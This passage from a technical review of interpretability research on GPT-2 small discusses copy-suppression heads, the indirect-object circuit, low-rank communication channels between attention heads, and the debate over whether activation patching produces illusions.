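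The object in the sentence also affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that their larger circuit reproduced and replaced the information that its added heads picked up from the object word with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack. The rest of the computation still ran on the original sentence. This corrected 107 of the errors. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. In those 68 sentences, a word like "bone" altered the S-inhibition heads' output enough to change the answer, though it is unknown which property of the word matters. The original circuit doesn't account for this because it treats objects as interchangeable.

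The MLPs are the other large gap. Replacing any single MLP after the first with its average output did little harm, while replacing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues replaced all the MLPs after the first at once, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. MLPs can't move information between positions, so they can't be what carries John's position from S2 to END. But they can change that information along the way, and path patching doesn't separate those changes from the heads' own effects.

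## Heads that suppress predictions rather than attention

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, make GPT-2 small worse at IOI by lowering Mary's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that, on ordinary text, head 10.7 mostly lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. This improves the model's predictions on average, but it hurts them in IOI because the right answer is a word already in the sentence.

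McDougall and colleagues call a head negative if it mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens. Their study of head 10.7 is the best evidence so far that a single attention head can have one describable job across ordinary text, whereas the IOI results cover 15 templates. But this job differs from that of the S-inhibition heads, and the study supports the idea of controller heads less than it might seem to.

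### Copy suppression in three steps

The standard example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is one already in the text, here "love".
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". The softmax passes the lost probability to the other words, "war" among them.

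In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 small continues with "love and love" when they ablate the head. In a less tidy example from ordinary text, earlier layers predict a second "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The head lowers the probability of "Adobe", which leaves more for "passwords".

To find out how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and recorded the change in loss at each position (−log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token). They sampled from the 5% of positions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the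 head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

### Evidence from the weights

That test covers only positions where the head helps a lot. The weights allow a check over GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Write u_t for the unembedding vector of token t, and e_s for the vector by which later layers recognise token s at an earlier position. Two tables then describe the head:

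```
QK table:  u_pᵀ W_QK e_s    score of source s when the model predicts p
OV table:  u_tᵀ W_OV e_s    change in the logit of t when the head attends to s
```

McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's output for the token alone as e_s, instead of the raw embedding, because GPT-2 seems to make little use of the raw embedding after that point. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

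If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each column of the OV table should have a strongly negative entry where t and s are the same token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token is among the ten whose logits fall most, and for 98.9% it is in the lowest 5%. In real text, the attended token was one of the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of the pairs of positions where the head's attention weight exceeded 10%.

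The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "their". The head also often suppresses a variant of the attended word more than the word itself. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

In the QK table, a query that contains only the prediction of a token should give its highest score to that same token. This holds for 95.7% of the vocabulary. But because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce logits, a head that merely attended to earlier copies of the *current* token might produce the same result. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing u_p in the query with e_p, so that the query represented the current token rather than the predicted one, and found a much weaker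 match.

### An ablation that leaves only copy suppression

Both tables describe an idealised head that receives one token's vector at each position. To measure how much of the head's real behaviour they account for, McDougall and colleagues devised the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, which deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. On "All's fair in love and" it works like this:

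1. They split the head's output at "and" into one vector for each earlier token, already multiplied by the attention weight.
2. They rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them at "and". For this they use the logit lens, which multiplies an unfinished residual stream by the unembedding matrix as though it were the final one. They keep the vectors from the top 5% of tokens, "love" included, and replace the rest with averages. This is the QK restriction.
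3. From each remaining vector they keep only the part along the attended token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part is negative. The vector from "love" can now lower "love", along with words whose unembedding vectors resemble it, but it can't raise "war" directly. This is the OV restriction.
4. They compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If D_CSPA is the average divergence after this ablation and D_MA the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct output with its mean, then

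```
effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA
```

The result is 76.9% with both restrictions. It rises to 88.1% in the 1% of positions where removing the head changes the output most. Other measures and variants give quite different numbers.

| What remains of head 10.7 | Measure | Share of effect kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OV restriction only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
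| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from predicted words alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with word families and a fitted correction for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is low partly because KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If the true next word is very unlikely, the head can change its logit, and so the loss, while barely changing the divergence. The 82% looks better because over- and underestimates of the loss cancel in the average. They have plenty of opportunity to do so, since the head makes the loss worse almost as often as it makes it better. (This is normal. Most heads in the last three layers do harm on more than a quarter of positions.)

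The 95.2% also needs careful interpretation, because the QK restriction discards tokens that the model doesn't predict but keeps the head's actual attention weights on the rest. The result therefore confirms that the head acts on predicted words, but doesn't test whether the prediction causes it to attend to them. The last two rows test this. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predicted words' unembedding directions, without any OV restriction, they kept only 25% of the effect. Counting related words and fitting two extra numbers per vocabulary token raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most strongly to a capitalised word. They take this to mean that their approximation misses some copy suppression, not that the head has a second function.

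The measure also isn't very specific to head 10.7. The same kind of restriction keeps more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, although 10.7 scores highest, so its 76.9% should be compared with their scores rather than with zero. The account also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given text, only which word it will suppress if it acts. Even so, no account of an S-inhibition head covers ordinary text nearly as well.

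### What sets the head's attention

Head 10.7 also depends on query composition. Whereas an S-inhibition head changes other heads' queries, head 10.7 has its own query changed by any component that has already written a prediction into the residual stream.

IOI shows this clearly. If o is a name mover's output at the last token, it changes a later negative head's preference for Mary over the first "John" by

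```
oᵀ W_QK,neg x_IO  −  oᵀ W_QK,neg x_S1
```

where W_QK,neg is the negative head's QK matrix. When the difference is positive, the name mover draws the negative head toward Mary and away from John. McDougall and colleagues broke the difference in 10.7's attention scores into contributions from every earlier component, and the largest came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. (The third name mover, 10.0, is in the same layer as 10.7 and cannot affect it.)

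They also replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences that contain three different names. The gap between attention to Mary and attention to the first "John" fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to 0.0006 for head 11.10. Without the name movers' prediction, the negative heads attend to the two names almost equally. This is also why removing the name movers harms the model's performance less than one would expect. The negative heads then suppress less, which is one form of self-repair.

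The name movers change head 10.7's attention weights, but they are not controller heads because they mainly write an answer. Head 10.7 responds to that answer because it is a prediction, and it still responds in other texts where the prediction comes from other components. Its attention depends more on the content of the residual stream than on any particular upstream head.

How head 10.7 detects a prediction is only partly clear. Adding more of the unembedding direction for "Mary" to the query increases the head's attention to "Mary", as the simple account requires. But when McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' contribution into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more. Name movers evidently write something besides the word itself that negative heads also read, and nobody has identified it.

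Head 10.7 does little to control other heads. McDougall and colleagues separately ablated its direct path to the logits and its indirect paths through later components, and found that most of its effect on the loss came through the direct path. Up to half of the small indirect effect goes through head 11.10, which has less left to suppress when 10.7 has already lowered the prediction for a word.

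### Anti-induction, and other models

Researchers had already described negative heads under other names. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described heads in large models that look like the opposite of induction heads. When "Ada" appears again after an earlier "Ada Lovelace", these heads attend to "Lovelace" and lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

In copy suppression, the induction heads have already predicted "Lovelace" by the time a later negative head forms its query. The negative head only has to find that word in the text and lower its logit, so it does not need to search for an earlier "Ada" as an induction head does.

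If the explanation is right, the heads that suppress names in IOI should also suppress continuations in repeated random tokens. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both tasks. Random tokens have neither the grammar nor the named people of IOI sentences, so a head that suppresses predictions in both settings is unlikely to be using an algorithm specific to either. The correlation excludes heads that scored positive on only one task, so it is weaker evidence about how often heads show one behaviour without the other.

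There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most suppressed the right answer in IOI. They also found weaker cases in Pythia, a family of open models trained for such research. They did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 medium or Pythia in as much detail as they had for head 10.7.

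### Entropy and calibration

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small sharpen its predictions. McDougall and colleagues measured this by subtracting one head's direct contribution from the final logits and recomputing the entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Head 10.7 raises entropy more than any other head, and 11.10 and 8.10 also raise it noticeably.

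Head 8.10 is a surprise here because it is an S-inhibition head in IOI. It is also the only head before layer 9 with more than a small direct effect on the loss. On ordinary text it seems to act on the logits as well as on other heads' attention, so its IOI label describes only part of what it does.

Higher entropy is useful only if the model was overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues report that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. They also report that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the head reduces overconfidence, removing that effect should make the model more overconfident, so one of the two statements is probably a slip, though this does not affect the entropy result.

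*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a separate predictor on the output of each of a model's 960 heads to see which carry information relevant to calibration. No head explained more than 10% of the variance, and it took 526 of them to gather 80% of the total signal. This doesn't rule out that a few heads matter for calibration, because a head can improve calibration without carrying much information about whether the answer is right. CORAL measured what one can read from a head's output, while McDougall and colleagues measured how that output changes the prediction.

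### Why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues propose three reasons why training might produce such heads, and describe all three as speculative.

The first is overconfidence. Suppose the model gives its favourite token a probability of 98%. Raising that to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.01 if the token is right. If it is wrong, the probability left for all the other tokens halves, and the loss rises by about 0.69. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the favourite is right more than about 98.5% of the time, and a head that suppresses overconfident predictions could reduce the loss. The entropy result is consistent with this explanation, but also with a head that formed for another reason and happens to have this effect.

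The second explanation is naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and negative heads may form to correct the resulting errors, such as "love and love". The theory predicts that suppression should not come before copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that copying came first in three Pythia models, for heads that suppress the repeated name in IOI.

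The third concerns models that, like GPT-2, use one matrix for both input and output. In these models, a token's input vector points roughly in the direction that raises the same token's logit, so before any layer has acted, the model tends to predict that the current token will repeat. Negative heads could cancel this tendency. The strongest ones McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and a set of similar models from Stanford, all of which share the matrix. The Pythia models use two separate matrices and still have negative heads, though weaker ones. Sharing the matrix may therefore strengthen copy suppression, but it can't be the only cause.

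All three theories predict that 10.7 would not suppress these function words, so the exceptions do not show which theory is right. Seeing "of" once makes a later "of" no more likely, so there is little naive copying to correct. Function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than average, which might lead to less confident predictions and would weaken the tendency of a word to predict itself.

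In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with one layer and two attention heads, small enough to retrain many times, to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers were drawn uniformly from 0 to 50, neighbours in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, and the heads divided the work, each copying numbers from its own ranges. When the training lists had an average gap of 2.2, one head's ranges shrank during training until the other head copied everything, and the first head then began to suppress whatever it attended to. The result also depended on how much the gaps varied. With a similar average gap, very little variation left one head almost inactive, more variation produced suppression, and still more produced the division of labour.

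In this sorting model, suppression makes predictions more confident. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised both the loss and the entropy. A head that only lowers tokens' scores can still make a prediction more confident if it lowers the alternatives more than the top token. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads adjust confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it in GPT-2 small, which is often wrong, and raising it in the sorting model, which is almost always right.

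The toy model lacks the step that makes 10.7 interesting, in which a prediction draws the attention of the head that will suppress it. Both of the toy model's heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head cannot read what the copying head has predicted. It attends to the same numbers because the two heads have similar QK circuits. The toy model shows that training data can determine whether a negative OV circuit appears, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2's negative heads read predictions.

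### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

Copy suppression affects factual accuracy when a text repeats something false. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete this by copying "Google" or by recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small gives the copied word the higher probability in 96% of cases.

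Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers from IOI, are among the heads that most favour "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose them most, together supplying about 70% of all the attention heads' push toward the true answer, "Apple". Both attend mainly to "Google", although Ortu and colleagues expected the heads on the factual side to get their information from "iPhone". They lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively and have no particular effect on "Apple", which gains only relative to "Google".

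Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The second experiment had a larger effect but is weaker evidence of how the unmodified model behaves, because it changes the weights after the softmax, so they no longer have to add up to 1, and because Ortu and colleagues chose the factor of five as the best of the four they tried. In normal operation, the two heads change the answer in about 3.5% of cases.

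Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, even without the false statement. After they filtered the data properly, the fivefold boost still raised the factual share from 5% to 46%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. More than half of the original prompts are about cars or computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Those two categories and telecommunications were the only ones where the boost made most answers factual. For films, celebrities and law, the false word was still the more common answer, and slightly different heads mattered.

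The wording of the prompt affects the answer about as much as the heads do. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention. Also boosting the two heads cut the false answers from 2,171 to 175, but the factual ones rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The model answered the remaining 1,400 or so prompts with some third word. This pattern would result from heads that merely suppress a repeated word, not from heads that promote the truth.

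Campregher et al. reach the same conclusion in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), where they find that strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts. Head 10.7 suppresses repetition, which can be mistaken for promoting factual accuracy because the repeated word is always false in the prompts that Ortu and colleagues wrote.

Dotsinski and colleagues could not find an equally concentrated opposition in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off its one strong copying head and, separately, boosted the two heads that most favoured the true answer, but the share of factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either the opposition is spread over more heads in that model, or the logit lens, which they used to find these heads, misses the ones that matter.

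A model can also reject an answer because heads support it less, without any head directly suppressing it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Copy suppression cannot act on "Madrid" here, because the word is not in the text for a head to attend to. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, several heads that normally use "Spain" to support "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" when the question contains "not". Restoring the information they would have carried from "Spain" without the "not" makes "Madrid" more likely again.

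Yoon and colleagues traced much of the change to a direction in the residual stream at the last token that is similar across questions. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The mechanism is unreliable. Across eight recent models, 37% to 71% of answers that were correct for the original question stayed the same when the question was negated, more often when the model had been confident. Head 10.7 attends more to a word the more strongly the model predicts it, so it suppresses strong predictions more than weak ones. The negation signal is much the same for every question and doesn't grow with the prediction, so a confident prediction of "Madrid" can outweigh it.

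## The case that control lies in narrow channels between heads

An S-inhibition head can write in 64 dimensions, but its main effect in the indirect object identification (IOI) task may need only one or two. The stronger of its two signals encodes a binary fact, whether the repeated name came first or second. It may therefore matter more to identify the signal and the few directions that carry it than the head that sends it. In this literature, a communication channel is a small set of directions in the residual stream that one head writes along and a later head reads from.

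In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for narrow channels between heads in the weights of GPT-2 small, then tested whether moving a signal along them changes where the name mover heads attend.

### Splitting a head into 64 parts

Their tool is the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For a head's OV matrix it gives

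```
W_OV x = Σ_i σ_i (v_iᵀ x) u_i
```

Each term measures how far the input x points along a direction v_i, multiplies the result by a singular value σ_i, and writes it along a direction u_i. The v_i are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the u_i. The singular values are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1.

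Because the head writes through only 64 dimensions, at most 64 singular values are above zero, and the head is an exact sum of 64 parts. Each part has rank one, which means its output lies on a single line whatever the input. Merullo and colleagues number the parts from zero, so 8.10.1 is the part of head 8.10 with the second-largest singular value.

The decomposition also explains why composition scores between whole matrices can miss a narrow link. Take W1 to be the relevant matrix of the later head, as in the definition of the score. For a single part of the earlier head, the singular value cancels and the score becomes

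```
c_i = ||W1 u_i|| / ||W1||
```

The score of the whole head then follows from the scores of its parts:

```
(whole score)² = Σ_i σ_i² c_i²  /  Σ_i σ_i²
```

The whole head's score is an average over its parts, weighted by the squared singular values. Suppose that all 64 singular values are equal, and that 63 parts score 0.04 and one scores 0.16. The whole head then scores 0.044, against 0.040 if the unusual part were like the others. A link four times as strong as the rest barely raises the average, and it raises it even less if its singular value is small.

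Splitting the earlier head also addresses half of Yamagiwa and colleagues' objection to the composition score. The directions that the earlier head amplifies most can no longer dominate the score, but those that the later head amplifies most still can.

### Links that whole matrices blur

Merullo and colleagues started from pairs of heads that earlier circuit studies had already connected, one for each of the three types of composition. When they compared whole matrices, these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. Two of the three pairs did stand out once they split the earlier head into parts.

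| Link | Composition | Parts of the earlier head that stand out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 to S-inhibition head 7.9 | value | two (3.0.1 and 3.0.2) |
| S-inhibition head 7.9 to name mover 9.9 | query | one (7.9.6) |
| Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 | key | none |

The other S-inhibition heads show the same pattern as head 7.9. For instance, part 8.6.2 scores five standard deviations above the average part of head 8.6 in its link to head 9.9. The parts that matter don't have the largest singular values, so someone who looked only at what a head writes most strongly would miss them.

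The induction circuit, the best-understood composition of all, does not use a narrow channel for key composition, which limits the view that control lies in such channels. A likely reason is that the message is too large. The previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, and one or two directions encode that poorly, whereas one direction is enough to encode "first or second". If so, we should expect narrow channels for simple signals.

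A high score between a part and a later head also doesn't establish what the link does. The part with the strongest link to 9.9's QK circuit belongs to head 8.3, which is not in the IOI circuit. Removing that part changes the name mover's preference between the two names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would fit next. In test sentences, it gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the verb (a book, after "reading") and about 5% to one that didn't. Adding a large multiple of the part's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the words 8.3 had picked out, but only from 9% to 12% on average and not in every example. The part was a real candidate based on the weights, and it took experiments on text to find that it has little to do with inhibition.

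Merullo and colleagues found another case in Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, where a single part of head 6.6 carries most of the inhibition signal to a name mover in layer 9. The query and key scores are hard to compute for models with rotary position embeddings. In this common design, the comparison of query and key depends on the distance between the tokens, so no single QK matrix describes the head.

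### Cutting a channel and writing to it

Merullo and colleagues first tested a channel by removing it. They set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's weights, and ran the model on IOI sentences. They then measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the name mentioned once minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-connected component lowered the score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference.

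Then they did the reverse and kept only the best-connected part of each S-inhibition head. The average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. These four best-connected parts, out of 256, therefore preserve a bit less than half of the heads' effect on attention, far more than an arbitrary choice would. The rest must come from parts that the channel account leaves out.

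The more striking experiment ignores the sentence altogether. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with α·u, where u is the output direction of part 8.10.1 and α is a number they chose. By the formula for query composition, this adds to 9.9's score for a source s the amount

```
α · uᵀ W_QK x_s
```

The experiment used 200 sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Lowering α raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and reduced it when that name came second. Raising α had the opposite effect. α therefore moved the name mover's attention between the first and second names, regardless of which was the right answer. Random heads and unrelated parts did not have this effect.

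The inserted vector is the same for every sentence, so it can't contain "John" or anything else from the text. The keys at the two names must therefore differ in a way that lets head 9.9 distinguish the first name from the second. This matches the position signal that Wang and colleagues had separated from the token signal, except that here a single number controls it.

The test of the duplicate-token channel is less direct. Adding a vector from the plane spanned by 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 at one of the two names in the opening clause changed which name the model avoided. In the IOI circuit, however, head 3.0 acts at the second mention of "John", so the experiment changed the signal at positions where the circuit doesn't use it. Better support comes from random token sequences, where the same two directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

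### Recalling an item from a list

On ordinary text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend back to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a task with more than two candidates. The first sentence lists some objects to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a ball. A second sentence names all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects.

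GPT-2 small does poorly, getting 64% right with three objects. Its accuracy falls as the list grows, and it tends to answer with the last object whether or not that is correct. The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in IOI.

Scaling one part at a time was no longer enough, because 9.9 mostly attended to the first or last object whatever the value of α. Merullo and colleagues then varied three parts together, one from each of the heads 7.9, 8.6 and, apparently, 8.10 (the paper prints 8.6.10, which looks like a slip). They tried every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of ten, 9,261 settings in all, and recorded which object 9.9 attended to most. For short lists, the settings divided neatly into regions, one for each position in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

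The formula for attention scores suggests why. Write b_1k for how strongly the key of object k responds to the first channel, and likewise for the other two:

```
score_k = base_k + α_1 b_1k + α_2 b_2k + α_3 b_3k
```

Suppose the base scores are similar. With one channel, the object with the largest response wins when α is positive and the one with the smallest response wins when α is negative. Nothing in between can win. With three channels, an object can win if its three responses, taken as a point in space, stick out from the others in some direction. The settings that select it form a wedge with its tip at the origin, and more objects mean thinner wedges. (This leaves out layer normalisation, so it is only a sketch.)

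To test whether the regions affect the answer, Merullo and colleagues set the three parts to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. It reached about 51% with eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The gains shrank for longer lists.

These gains are evidence that the channel can make head 9.9 pick an object by its place in the list. They don't mean that the model became better at finding the missing object, because the experimenters chose the region by looking up the place of the correct answer. With eight objects, the model still reaches only 51% even when the experimenters supply the right place, which is the best evidence for a capacity limit. It is weaker evidence that this limit causes the model's own errors, which could equally arise earlier, when the model works out which object is missing.

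### Starting from the head that reads

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the QK matrix of the head that reads, whereas *Talking Heads* splits the matrix of the head that writes, and they do it for one attention score at a time. They do this because almost every earlier head writes something into the query or key directions of a given later head, so overlap alone does not identify the heads that matter.

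Applying the singular value decomposition to W_QK turns the score into a sum of up to 64 terms:

```
score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k (u_kᵀ x_d)(v_kᵀ x_s)
```

A term is large and positive only if the destination vector points along u_k and the source vector along v_k, with matching signs. Other terms can be negative. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and call the rest the signal. If the terms were 6, 4, 1, 1, −1 and −2, they would keep 6 and 4. In GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, they typically keep 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

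They then trace the score back to its sources. For each earlier head, they take what it added at the destination and measure its component along each retained u_k. They do the same at the source with the v_k. They trace the heads with large values next. The method takes a single run of the model on a single sentence, with no comparison sentences. Because it removes nothing, it doesn't trigger backup heads. Franco and Crovella report that most of the links they found affect performance on IOI when they intervene on them, and that the traces contain many redundant paths.

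Merullo and colleagues treated channels as fixed parts of the weights and picked one or two by hand. Franco and Crovella find that which singular vectors matter depends on the text. A head can then have many potential channels and use a few of them at any moment, so a list of channels taken from the weights would not show which are in use.

The noise rule can cause traces to miss inhibition. The terms it retains are all positive, and the traces cover cases in which a head gives more than half of its attention to one token. The traces explain why a name mover attends to "Mary". An earlier head that only lowered the score of the first "John" would also move attention to "Mary", through the softmax, but a trace of the score for "Mary" could miss it.

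### What enters a name mover's query

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, needed a reliable description of the IOI circuit's signals to compare automatic methods against, so they built one from labelled sentences. They described each sentence by three facts: the once-mentioned name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. To get the vector for, say, "the repeated name is John" at some point in the circuit, they averaged the activations there over all sentences with that property and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

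```
average + (once-mentioned name: Mary) + (repeated name: John) + (order: Mary first)
```

To test the description, they changed one fact by swapping one vector for another. The model then made the same prediction as with a real activation from a suitably altered sentence more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit. (For the repeated name this is a weak test, since leaving the activation alone often gives the same prediction.)

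When queries and keys are both written as such sums, an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of facts. For name mover 10.0, almost all pairs contribute close to nothing. The repeated name in the query lowers the score of the position where that name appears, and the order in the query interacts with the order in the keys. The 2022 circuit predicts both effects. A third effect was new, in which the once-mentioned name is also in 10.0's query and lowers 10.0's attention to "Mary", the correct answer.

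Makelov and colleagues then found that the S-inhibition heads contribute the order of the names and the repeated name to 10.0's query, but no significant information about Mary. That information comes from 9.6 and 9.9, the name movers one layer below, which have already copied her name to the last position. The names' identities lower 10.0's attention to both of them, so effectively only their order distinguishes them. The other two name movers show no such inhibition of the correct name.

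Heads 9.6 and 9.9 give the clearest reason to explain control by signals rather than by whole heads. They would not normally be called controller heads, yet part of their output reduces another head's attention to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that output from the same two heads *increases* the attention of negative head 10.7 to "Mary". Whether the output attracts or inhibits attention depends on the head that reads it, so "inhibition head" describes the relationship between the head writing the output and the head reading it.

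The same analysis shows a limit to how narrow the channels are. The position signal needs only one direction, but the token signal has a separate vector for each name, so it doesn't fit into one dimension. In the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their swaps, the token signal has somewhat less than half the weight of the position signal, which makes it a real part of what the S-inhibition heads send.

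### The dormant-pathway objection

Several of these experiments change an activation along a chosen direction and observe what the model does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that such an experiment can succeed even if the model does not use the direction. A patch along a unit vector v replaces one coordinate of the activation h with its value h′ from another text:

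```
h_patched = h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh) v
```

Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

```
h = (x, 0, x)        y = 2·h_2 + h_3
```

The third unit carries the input to the output, so the two are always equal. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Now let v point equally along the first two units, and patch along v from x = 5 into x = 1. The two activations differ along v because of the first unit, so the patch changes both the first and second units, and h becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if v had carried the input. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second, which does.

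They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to IOI. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on anything later. The table shows the effect of replacing activations with those from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. A 100% fall in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average.

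| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the repeated name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers can't receive | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
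| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's activation along one direction appears to move the model almost halfway to a tie between the right and wrong answers, while replacing the entire activation slightly strengthens its preference for the right one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found effective directions of this kind even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

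Patching the direction in the residual stream, by contrast, has an effect similar to replacing the whole stream, and the effect remains similar without the ignored part of the patch. The trained direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Nothing can bypass the patch, because everything that reaches later layers at the last token passes through the residual stream at that point.

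### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method that trains such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, so nearly every useful direction has an ignored part, and a patch that depends on that part may still reflect something real in the model.

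Wu and colleagues try to prove this with the small network. Everyone agrees that its third unit carries the signal. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the only direction that everyone accepts.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the vector's length, however. The patching formula assumes a unit vector, but this one has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling actually shrinks it. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test still can't separate good directions from bad ones. This is true of any network with a single output, because removing the ignored part of any direction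 leaves a vector along the same line. Makelov, Lange and Nanda noted that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the roles.

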